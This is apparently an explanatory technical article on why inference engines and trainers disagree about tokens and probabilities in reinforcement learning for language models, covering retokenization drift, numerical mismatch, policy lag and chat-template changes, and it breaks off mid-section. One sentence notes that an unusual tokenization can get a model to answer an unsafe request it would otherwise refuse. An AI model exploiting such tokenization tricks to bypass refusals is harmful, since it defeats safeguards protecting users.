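# Token-level mismatches between generation and training in reinforcement learning for language models

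## How reinforcement learning generates text and trains on it

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text, often to improve its mathematics, programming and use of software tools. Generating the responses and working out how each weight affects their probability are different computations, and most current systems use separate programs for them. An *inference engine*, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the responses, and a *trainer*, such as FSDP or Megatron, recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights.

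Although both programs load the same model, they often record different tokens for the same response or compute different probabilities for them, usually without an error message. *Generation-training mismatch* means any difference between how tokens were produced and how the trainer treats them. Following a single response through the whole pipeline is the easiest way to see where such differences can arise.

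### One rollout, from messages to tokens and back

A language model operates on *token IDs*, integers that each stand for one piece of text in a fixed vocabulary. A *tokenizer* is a program that converts strings into lists of token IDs (*encoding*) and back (*decoding*). A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant, tool) and content. A *chat template* is a set of rules for converting this list into one string before encoding, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends.

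Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training models to use tools, lists the token IDs for a short exchange. Under the template of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, the question "What's 2+2?" and the answer "4." become 40 tokens. Twenty-one of these belong to a system message that the template adds automatically. The characters "2+2" are encoded as 17, 10, 17. The model would have sampled only three of the 40 tokens: 19 for "4", 13 for the full stop and 151645 for the marker that ends the turn.

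The model can also be given a calculator. The inference engine receives the encoded question and generates one token at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary given everything so far, draws one entry at random according to those probabilities and appends it. In Hugging Face's example, the output is 21 token IDs, which decode to a call to a calculator function with the argument "2+2". Software around the model parses that text, runs the calculator and gets 4. The result then enters the conversation as a tool message, which takes up 18 more token IDs once the template has added markers and opened the next turn. The engine then continues generating, and if the model answers "4." it samples three more tokens. The whole sequence, including the tool call and its result, is one *rollout*.

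When the rollout ends, the grader assigns a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then runs the model over the finished sequence to compute each token's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability). The model did not choose the 18 tokens of the tool message, so the trainer excludes them with a *loss mask*, a list of zeros and ones that marks which positions count. That leaves 24 tokens to learn from.

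NVIDIA's training library documentation, *On-Policy Corrections*, lists six forms that the data takes in a single request to a model: a list of messages, a templated string, the prompt's token IDs, the generated token IDs, the generated text and a parsed response. In a rollout with tool calls, the data goes through all six forms at every call. The later conversions lose information, and the next call starts from their output.

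### From a reward to a gradient

The aim of training is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for a response, $R(x,y)$ for its reward and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it.

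Nobody can sum over all possible responses in order to differentiate $J$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the standard way round this. For a single prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

because the gradient of a function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm. The right-hand sum is an average over responses, each weighted by how often the model writes it. So a program can estimate it by letting the model write a few. And since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the result separates into one term per token:

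$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. The factor $A_t$, the *advantage*, measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline; a negative advantage makes the token less likely. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average, provided the baseline does not depend on the token drawn. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero and the baseline term averages to zero.

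*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which then applies to every token in that answer. With four attempts and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the right answer gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

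Because sampling is expensive, trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step the weights have moved and the batch no longer comes from the current policy. GRPO deals with this as the older *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) does, with a ratio and a clip:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right],$$

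$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

In this formula, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the set of weights that generated the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.2. The ratio $\rho$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Multiplying by $\rho$ corrects for using samples from the old weights to train the current ones. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models switch it off.

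The minimum makes the clip one-sided. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. In both cases the token's probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its ordinary gradient. At the first step on a fresh batch, every $\rho$ equals one and no token is clipped, as long as the same program computes the numerator and denominator of $\rho$.

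### Why there are two programs, and why the formulas need them to agree

For speed, frameworks generate responses with software built for throughput and train with separate software that can compute gradients. An engine must generate the tokens of a response one after another, whereas a trainer can process all positions of a finished response at once. Lambert puts answers from reasoning models at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, which makes generation a much tighter bottleneck than training.

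Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote out what this does to the simplest update rule. In place of one policy there are now two, and the trainer in effect computes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

The step from the sum to the average in the derivation above requires the policy that generates the responses to be the same function as the policy inside the logarithm. If the engine and the trainer compute slightly different functions, the expression is generally no longer the gradient of the expected reward. The argument that a baseline adds no bias also fails, because the gradients of the trainer's log-probabilities need not sum to zero when weighted by the engine's probabilities.

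Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the same distribution that the update changes, and *off-policy* otherwise. Papers differ in how strictly they apply this definition. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls a run on-policy when the two policies are identical apart from the discrepancy between the programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run as nominally on-policy but in fact off-policy. The stricter reading seems more useful, because practitioners are likely to miss a difference that persists when the weights are equal.

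Zheng and colleagues partly answer the question of how close the two distributions have to be. The reward belongs to a whole response, so an exact correction would multiply it by the ratio of the whole response's probabilities under the two distributions, which is the product of all the per-token ratios. If each of these is $1+\delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ small, the product is roughly $1+\sum_t\delta_t$, and the usual token-by-token objective amounts to using that approximation. The approximation gets worse as responses get longer. For example, a ratio of 1.001 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of 2.72, while the approximation gives 2. Real deviations vary in sign and partly cancel, so this example is harsher than typical cases, but a discrepancy that looks negligible for one token may still matter over a long answer.

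### Where the two programs can disagree

To compute the log-probability of a sampled token, the trainer needs the token, the context before it and a calculation that matches the engine's. Any of the three can be wrong independently of the others, and all three errors can occur in the calculator exchange.

Different lists of token IDs can decode to the same string. If the surrounding software stores the calculator call as text and the trainer encodes that text again, some of the 21 IDs may change even though the text is identical. The trainer then computes the gradient on tokens that the model never sampled. The name for this, *retokenization drift*, comes from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*.

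The trainer can evaluate the right tokens after the wrong context. The final answer "4." comes after the calculator call. If the software has stored that call as a parsed message, the template has to write it out again for the next turn, and it may space or order the arguments differently. The trainer may then evaluate the last three tokens unchanged, but after a different context from the one in which the model generated them. NVIDIA's documentation also includes deliberate edits to the context, such as when agent programs summarize earlier history to save room or templates delete earlier reasoning. LMSYS (2026), writing for users of the training framework Miles, covers both tokens and context with a single test, which is whether the trainer evaluates exactly the sequence that the engine consumed and produced.

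Even when the tokens and context are identical, the engine and the trainer assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights, because they run different low-level code with different rounding. This is called *numerical mismatch*. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces it along a sentence in which the model Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At most positions, the two programs assign nearly the same probabilities. At "that", however, the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In the calculator exchange, any of the 24 sampled tokens could have a discrepancy of this kind.

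*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) tabulates the sources of mismatch by the part of the system that has to correct them. Its "sequence identity" entry covers re-encoded text, and its "engine numerics" entry covers differences in precision and code. It also lists two other ways the generation and training probabilities can differ.

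One source of mismatch is the age of the weights. In asynchronous systems, the engine keeps sampling with the weights it last received while the trainer updates its own copy. The resulting difference is called *policy lag*. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single response may even span several versions of the model, so the calculator call could come from one set of weights and the final answer from the next.

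The remaining source is misreporting, where the engine records a probability other than the one it used. Many engines offer top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability $p$ and discards the rest. If the surviving tokens add up to 0.90, a token with an original probability of 0.60 actually has a 0.67 chance of being sampled. If the engine logs 0.60, the error carries into every later calculation. Yao and colleagues found in August 2025 that the then-current vLLM engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities used for sampling, and they had to patch it. Li and colleagues also list response selection, such as filtering rollouts by reward or postponing the long ones. This is a different sort of problem because it changes which rollouts make up a batch but not the individual tokens.

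Numerical mismatch and policy lag both make the trainer's probability for a token differ from the engine's. The two effects can be separated exactly if the trainer also evaluates the token at the old weights. Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.40, the trainer gives it 0.42 at the same weights, and after some updates the trainer gives it 0.50. The overall ratio, 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, is the product of a *mismatch ratio*, 0.42/0.40 = 1.05, and an update ratio, 0.50/0.42 ≈ 1.19. Li and colleagues use the same identity in logarithms, where the two parts add.

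In this example, the choice of denominator determines whether a token with a positive advantage contributes to the update when the ratio is clipped at 1.2. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, $\rho$ is 1.19 and the token stays in the update. If the trainer uses the engine's recorded probability, $\rho$ is 1.25 and the token drops out. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* calls these options recomputation and bypass. Frameworks offer both, but neither makes the engine and the trainer compute the same probability for the token.

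Better engineering can remove some sources of mismatch. According to Li and colleagues, once a system passes token IDs along unchanged, reports the distribution it actually sampled from and selects rollouts without regard to their outcome, the learning algorithm has to handle only the age of the weights and the numerics. The effect of the remaining mismatch depends on what it does to the gradient and what the model learns to do as a result. It may add noise that averages out, or it may push the weights steadily in a direction that the reward does not favour. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) observes that the inference engine's policy generates the rollouts and is the one deployed, while the optimizer works on the trainer's version. Reward curves and gradient measurements can go a long way towards showing how a mismatch affects the gradient, but showing how it affects behaviour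 requires evidence of what the trained model does.

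## Re-encoding text into different tokens

The Agent Lightning team at Microsoft Research, which develops agent-training software, introduced the term *retokenization drift* on the vLLM project's blog in October 2025. The team attributed the drift partly to rewritten tool calls and differing chat templates, which usually change the text as well as its tokens. In the simplest case, decoding and re-encoding change the token IDs but leave the text unchanged. Dong and Qin (2026) point out in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that systems researchers had given good reasons for avoiding such re-encoding but had not measured its effect on a training update.

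### Why one string has many encodings

Most language models split text with *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) outlines. A program splits a corpus into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new token. To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from bytes and applies the learned merges in the same order, so a given string always produces the same tokens. But the shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary after a merge and still decode to text.

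*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "the" (token ID 1169), "t" (83), "he" (258), "th" (400) and "e" (68). Token 1169, 83 followed by 258, and 400 followed by 68 therefore all decode to "the", but the encoder outputs only 1169 for that string.

The encoder $\tau$ maps a string to a token sequence, and the decoder $\kappa$ maps a token sequence to a string. Every string $s$ satisfies $\kappa(\tau(s))=s$, but only some token sequences $z$ satisfy $\tau(\kappa(z))=z$. Vieira and colleagues call these sequences *canonical*. A *noncanonical* sequence decodes to valid text, but encoding that text produces a different sequence. The number of noncanonical sequences for a text grows exponentially with the text's length, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds.

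LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) says the encoder typically chooses the longest match, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but has exceptions because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order. For example, GPT-2's encoder splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing" even though "Th" and "ing" are both tokens. Re-encoding can even lengthen a sequence, as when the two tokens "Th" and "inging" become the three tokens "T", "hing" and "ing". The result may also depend on the text that follows. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two newlines as one token at the end of a text, but as two tokens if the letter "I" follows, because it divides text into chunks before merging and puts the newlines in separate chunks in the second case.

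### How a model comes to sample a noncanonical sequence

During pretraining, a model sees only canonical sequences. During generation, however, a softmax function converts the model's scores (*logits*) into probabilities and never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so "Hel" keeps a small probability where "Hello" would be the normal choice. In LMSYS's example, the model samples "Hel" and then "lo", and the encoder turns the decoded text into the single token "Hello". In the Agent Lightning team's example, re-encoding turns "H" and "AVING" into "HAV" and "ING", which moves the boundary but keeps the number of tokens the same.

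Such samples are uncommon. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that in practice the canonical sequence is the most likely encoding of a text and carries nearly all of the text's probability. Longer responses provide more opportunities for a departure, and under BPE one departure is enough. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that a noncanonical sequence stays noncanonical whatever token comes next. (Rules that divide the text before merging do create exceptions, such as GPT-2's two newlines.)

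Much of the apparent disagreement about how common drift is comes from counting affected rollouts in some cases and affected tokens in others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model departs from the canonical sequence at one token in 10,000, independently at each token. Then about 10% of its 1,000-token rollouts and about 63% of its 10,000-token rollouts would contain a departure, although the fraction of tokens affected would be the same.

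### What the trainer does with tokens the model did not sample

The reward depends on the text, so re-encoding does not change it. If the model sampled "Hel" and "lo" and the trainer re-encodes them as "Hello", the trainer applies the advantage to "Hello" instead of to the two tokens the model sampled. It raises the probability of "Hello" if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

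When re-encoding changes a token in a successful rollout, training credits the new token and, because of the softmax, also makes the sampled one less likely. A gradient step on token $z$ adds $\lambda(1-\pi(z))$ to its logit and subtracts $\lambda\pi(v)$ from the logit of every other token $v$, where $\lambda$ combines the advantage and the learning rate. Suppose the model samples "Hel", which has probability 0.02, and re-encoding replaces it with "Hello", which has probability 0.90. Training on the sampled token would raise the logit of "Hel" by $0.98\lambda$ and lower that of "Hello" by $0.90\lambda$. Training on the re-encoded token instead raises the logit of "Hello" by $0.10\lambda$ and lowers that of "Hel" by $0.02\lambda$. A real network computes its logits from shared weights, so the actual changes won't match these numbers exactly, but the directions of the two gradients differ for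 the same reason.

Later tokens also change, since the trainer evaluates them after "Hello" instead of after "Hel" and "lo". For a single prompt, with advantages $A(z)$ and everything else exact, the error in the average gradient is

$$\sum_{z:\,\tau(\kappa(z))\neq z}\pi(z)\,A(z)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau(\kappa(z)))-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\right].$$

The bracket is how much re-encoding changes one rollout's gradient, which can be a large amount, and $\pi(z)$ is the probability of sampling that rollout. Canonical rollouts contribute nothing to the error. Whether the error matters depends on both quantities, and Dong and Qin measured something close to each.

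Token-level importance weights cannot correct for re-encoding because they require the trainer's and the engine's probabilities for the same token. Truncated importance sampling, which *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes for numerical mismatch, multiplies each token's contribution by its mismatch ratio, the trainer's probability divided by the engine's. After re-encoding, the engine's recorded probabilities are for "Hel" and "lo" and the trainer's is for "Hello", so no token has both. The Agent Lightning team also concludes that a token-level weight cannot correct the effect, since it does not occur at the level of individual tokens.

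A program may compute a ratio even when the tokens don't match. If the two lists differ in length, the code may eventually fail with a shape mismatch, a symptom Hugging Face mentions. With "H", "AVING" against "HAV", "ING", the lengths agree, and the program would divide the probability of "HAV" by that of "H" without raising an error. The problem is even harder to notice if the trainer recomputes the old probabilities on its own tokens, because every ratio on a fresh batch is then exactly one. Comparing the total probability of the string under the two programs would avoid the pairing problem, but this requires summing over all encodings, which Dong and Qin note is computationally hard.

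### How far re-encoding moves one update

Dong and Qin measured the effect on a single update. They compared updates from one shared checkpoint on the same rollouts, because completed training runs are noisy and two runs that start to differ soon generate different data. One update used the token IDs as the model had sampled them. For the other, they replaced each selected token with two shorter tokens that decode to the same text, such as "T" and "he" for "The". Prompts, rewards and advantages were identical. Splitting tokens is mostly the reverse of what a re-encoding trainer does, but it let them choose which tokens to change and how many.

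Each update consisted of four optimization steps on a batch of eight rollouts. In most of the experiments, the steps changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that stands in for training the whole model. If $\Delta W_{\mathrm{canon}}$ and $\Delta W_{\mathrm{re}}$ are the resulting changes in the trainable weights, the normalized distance between them is

$$c=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_{\mathrm{canon}}-\Delta W_{\mathrm{re}}\rVert}{\frac12\left(\lVert\Delta W_{\mathrm{canon}}\rVert+\lVert\Delta W_{\mathrm{re}}\rVert\right)}.$$

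The distance $c$ is 0 for identical updates, $\sqrt2$ for perpendicular updates of equal length, and 2 for opposite ones. To judge whether a distance is large, Dong and Qin also computed $c$ between the original update and an update on a different batch from the same task. The ratio $R$ is the mean distance caused by re-encoding divided by the mean distance caused by replacing the batch. When $R=1$, re-encoding moves the update as far, on average, as replacing the batch does.

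An $R$ near one means a large displacement, because the reference distance is itself large. In the main setting, two updates on different batches had an average distance of 1.160 and a cosine similarity of only 0.308. $R$ measures displacement in weight space and does not directly measure accuracy.

In the main setting, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one random token per rollout, about one token in 25, gave $R=0.556$, so re-encoding changed the update a little over half as much as using a different batch did. The effect grew with the *dose*, the fraction of tokens split. Dong and Qin also replaced the optimizer's update with the plain loss gradient, because the first step of their optimizer, AdamW, moves every weight by roughly the same amount regardless of gradient size. Under AdamW, a small edit that flips the sign of a tiny gradient could therefore look much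 more important than it is.

| Tokens split in each rollout | $R$, optimizer update | $R$, bare gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, random positions | 0.475 | 0.344 |
| 10%, random positions | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| About a third, random positions | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| One token, earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| One token, random position | 0.556 | 0.426 |
| One token, latest possible | 0.433 | 0.268 |

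The optimizer inflates the effect of small edits, but most of that effect remains in the raw gradient, where the differences between doses and positions are larger. The gradient check covers only one model, task and objective, but $R$ rose with the dose in all four models tested on addition, and also rose on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With about a third of the tokens split, it reached 1.09 for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.03 for Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training every weight instead of an adapter lowered the average $R$ from 0.764 to 0.511. None of the five training objectives tested, which weight tokens differently, removed the displacement.

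It is less clear why an early split matters more than a late one. An early split changes the context for more of the response, but this does not fully explain the difference, because splits with the same fraction of the response after them did not give similar values of $R$. The earliest and latest tokens can also differ in identity and probability, so the experiment compares ways of choosing tokens and does not isolate the effect of position.

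A large displacement could still average out over many batches. To test this, Dong and Qin measured how well the differences between the two updates lined up across batches, using a statistic $\rho$ that is zero for unrelated directions and one for identical displacements. It rose from 0.026 at the 3% dose to 0.145 with a third of the tokens split, and was 0.160 for one early token per rollout. In the control, which replaced the batch without re-encoding, $\rho$ was 0.011 in these runs. The difference between the lowest dose and the control is small compared with the control's spread, so the rise with dose is better evidence than the value at the lowest dose.

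These alignments look small, but the shared component grows in proportion to the number of batches, while the rest grows only with the square root of that number. Dong and Qin calculate that, for batches at a single checkpoint, the shared component dominates after about 8 batches at the highest dose and about 40 at the lowest. Alignment within a checkpoint was still 0.092 after 64 warmup updates. Accumulation over a training run depends on whether the direction is similar from one checkpoint to the next, which they did not measure.

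By the same reasoning, $R$ should rise with batch size, because a larger batch reduces the ordinary variation between batches but not the shared displacement. Dong and Qin tested only batches of eight, but they predict that $R$ for one randomly placed split would double at about 650 rollouts per batch.

### A two-character proof about reweighting

Since five objectives had failed to remove the effect, Dong and Qin asked whether any weighting could. They proved that in a small model, no weighting can remove it unless a special symmetry holds.

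The model generates strings of two characters, each *a* or *b*. A coarse tokenization has one token for each of the four strings and stores one row of logits. A fine tokenization has one token per character and stores three rows: one for the first character, one for the second character after *a*, and one for the second character after *b*. Both start from the same distribution over strings. The model samples *ab*, and a gradient step, scaled by arbitrary weights, updates the logits under each tokenization.

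Under the coarse tokenization, the step with weight $\lambda$ lowers the logit of each unsampled string in proportion to its probability. The ratio of *ba* to *bb* therefore changes. With $\pi'$ for the distribution after the step,

$$\frac{\pi'(ba)}{\pi'(bb)}=e^{-\lambda[\pi(ba)-\pi(bb)]}\cdot\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}.$$

Under the fine tokenization, the step changes only the row for the first character and the row after *a*. The ratio of *ba* to *bb* depends only on the row after *b*, so it stays fixed whatever the weights. With $\pi(ba)=0.3$, $\pi(bb)=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the coarse step reduces the ratio from 3 to about 2.46, while the fine step leaves it at 3.

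If the two probabilities differ, the tokenizations can agree on this ratio only if $\lambda=0$. The coarse distribution then does not change, so the fine one must not change either. Any nonzero weight on the first character would change the probability of starting with *a*, and any nonzero weight on the second would change the probability of *b* after *a*, so both weights must be zero. The tokenizations therefore agree only when there is no update. The argument does not depend on how the weights are computed, so it covers per-token weights, length normalization, whole-sequence ratios and clipping. One sampled string is enough to prove this, because a weighting that worked for every batch would have to work for this one.

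The condition $\pi(ba)\neq\pi(bb)$ is necessary because, starting from four equally likely strings, a coarse step with weight $\lambda$ produces the same distribution as a fine step with weights $\log((e^\lambda+1)/2)$ on the first character and $\lambda$ on the second. But a usable rule has to work from every starting distribution, and any such rule that varies continuously with the distribution must be zero everywhere.

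The proof also depends on using the full softmax gradient, including the part that lowers the logits of unsampled tokens, and on keeping separate tables for the two tokenizations. A neural network uses the same weights for all encodings, so changing one row changes others. The evidence for networks is experimental. Five particular objectives left a substantial displacement, which is much weaker evidence than an impossibility theorem. Still, the proof explains why a better loss coefficient is an unpromising way to deal with re-encoded tokens.

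### How often the tokens change in practice

These experiments changed at least 3% of tokens. To find out how many tokens a real re-encoding would change, Dong and Qin sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts from each of the four models, on addition and on GSM8K with and without a chat template. They then decoded and re-encoded all 2,048 responses from each model in each setting.

Re-encoding changed the most responses for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K: 83 (4.1%) without the chat template and 106 (5.2%) with it. In the other ten settings, it changed no more than eight. An affected response differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens changed in any setting, less than a thirtieth of the smallest dose. Of the 274 altered stretches of tokens, 201 merged tokens that the model had sampled separately, 65 moved a boundary and 8 split a token.

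So an update can be very sensitive to re-encoding even though re-encoding rarely alters rollouts in an ordinary run. In the formula for the gradient error, the bracketed term is large and the probability multiplying it is small. At the worst rate in the audit, about two-thirds of batches of eight rollouts would contain no altered rollouts, so re-encoding would not change their updates. Dong and Qin's values of $R$ can't be used to estimate how much the updates from the remaining batches would change, because the fitted curves do not extend below the tested doses. Dong and Qin also could not test merging at comparable doses, because real rollouts had too few places to merge.

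The audit probably understates how much this problem affects some systems. Its responses were short, limited to 200 tokens on GSM8K and 24 on addition. It also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens, presumably including many that start a noncanonical sequence. Agent rollouts can be much longer. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a terminal agent on roughly 10,000 sampled tokens per rollout. At that length, many more rollouts could contain an altered token, even if the fraction of tokens affected stayed below one in a thousand.

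Dong and Qin also tested whether the sensitivity affects the outcome of training. In a preregistered experiment, they trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. Both models in a pair trained for 300 updates on the same fixed pool of 768 rollouts in the same order, but one used the sampled tokens and the other used a version with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens did better in 14 of the 18 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Its mean advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

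The planned analysis excluded pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy, and it gave a firmer answer. Without those two pairs, the mean rose to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. Dong and Qin nevertheless put the result for all 18 pairs first, rightly, because the rule removes pairs in which the sampled-token model did badly, and both removed pairs had favoured the other model. Chance differences were also large. In 16 control pairs that differed only in batch order, the gap in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

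The result suggests a small harm at a mismatch rate at least 125 times higher than the audit found. Any harm at realistic rates would be very hard to detect with this design. The experiment also leaves out the feedback loop in which an altered model produces altered data, because neither model generated new rollouts.

### Does drift destabilize training?

The Agent Lightning team wrote in 2025 that retokenization drift destabilizes training, "possibly" by making the updates off-policy, but gave no measurements. *Miles v0.1* (2026) also warns that the mismatch degrades the policy, and says the resulting update is on a trajectory that never occurred. *GLM-5* (2026) says that preserving the sampled tokens is critical for asynchronous reinforcement learning. *ProRL Agent* (2026) adopts the Agent Lightning team's term and passes token IDs through the whole pipeline to eliminate the drift.

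No available measurement isolates the effect of changing the tokens while leaving the text identical. *AT$^2$PO* (2026) compares training Qwen3-4B on preserved tokens with training it on re-encoded text, in a task where the model calls tools. With preserved tokens, the gradient norm and the randomness of the model's choices stayed steady, with no sign of collapse. But the pipeline that re-encoded text also decoded responses to parse them and call tools, so the text itself may have changed. Yang and colleagues report that the average gap in log-probability between engine and trainer fell from 0.021 to 0.013 after they preserved the tokens and made the trainer use the engine's choice of experts. The reported figures do not separate the effects of these two fixes.

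Dong and Qin's own tests point towards the other causes. They re-applied chat templates to six constructed conversations and rewrote nine tool calls, and the tokens never changed unless the text did too. Encoding a model's output and a tool's output together instead of separately, with the text unchanged, altered the tokens at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. The Agent Lightning team may well have seen instability in tool-using agents, but lossless re-encoding at the rates in the audit seems unlikely to be the main cause. Changes to the conversation itself are more likely.

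Dong and Qin cite evidence that models largely cope well with noncanonical input. That evidence is about reading prompts, so it does not settle whether drift harms training, where it changes which outputs receive the gradient. They also cite an exception to this robustness, in which an unusual tokenization can get a model to answer an unsafe request that it would refuse under the normal one.

Lossless drift can also affect training indirectly by changing the advantage. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) merges successive model calls into one training sample only if the next prompt begins with exactly the earlier tokens, so a changed token ID splits a rollout into separate samples. Suppose one rollout earns a reward of 1 and becomes three samples, while another earns 0 and remains one sample. The baseline is 0.5 if rewards are averaged over rollouts, but 0.75 if they are averaged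 over samples. Averaging over samples therefore lowers each successful sample's advantage from 0.5 to 0.25 and the failed sample's from −0.5 to −0.75, before any division by the standard deviation.

He and colleagues call retokenization incidental and say it should not alter the advantage, so they compute the baseline over rollouts. With a baseline over samples, a single changed token ID can alter the advantages of every rollout in its group, including those whose tokens did not change when re-encoded. Only 36% of rollouts in their coding-agent runs remained a single sample, but summaries of earlier history and helper agents can also split rollouts, and they do not report how many splits came from retokenization alone.

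## Chat templates and tool calls that change the conversation

Chat templates, tool-call parsers and the *agent harness* (the program that runs the tools and assembles each prompt) can change the text of a conversation, whereas re-encoding identical text changes only the token IDs. For example, the next prompt may contain the model's last tool call with different spacing, or omit its earlier reasoning.

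He and colleagues treat a rollout as a list of calls to the model, $(p_1,a_1),(p_2,a_2),\dots$, where $p_i$ is the prompt the engine received and $a_i$ is the response it sampled. Training on each pair separately avoids the problem because the trainer conditions each response on the prompt that produced it. But this is slow, since each prompt repeats most of the previous one. LMSYS estimates that a typical software-engineering task takes 30 to 50 turns and that joining them into one sequence cuts the computation by an order of magnitude.

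Joining the turns works if $p_2$ begins with exactly $p_1$ followed by $a_1$. If $p_2$ instead contains an altered version, $\hat a_1$, no single sequence is correct for both calls. If the trainer keeps $a_1$, it scores the second response after a context that the engine never received. If it uses $\hat a_1$, the second response has its true context, but the trainer computes the first turn's gradient on text that the model did not write. When the trainer keeps $a_1$, the tokens still pair up, so a program can compute a mismatch ratio for each of them. But that ratio combines numerical error with the effect of the changed context, and we can't separate the two from the ratio alone.

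The layout of a conversation may affect a model's performance even when the content stays the same. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared two layouts of the same history, one with a role for each message and one with everything pasted into a single user turn. With each of three Qwen models, the layout with separate roles scored about 6–8% higher on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark. However, this is a far bigger change than a missing space, so smaller changes may matter less, and the comparison measured accuracy, not gradients.

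### Rendering messages together and apart

A chat template is a small program that takes the whole list of messages as input, so its output for one message can depend on the others. He and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{Template}(A\,\|\,B)\neq\mathrm{Template}(A)\,\|\,\mathrm{Template}(B),$$

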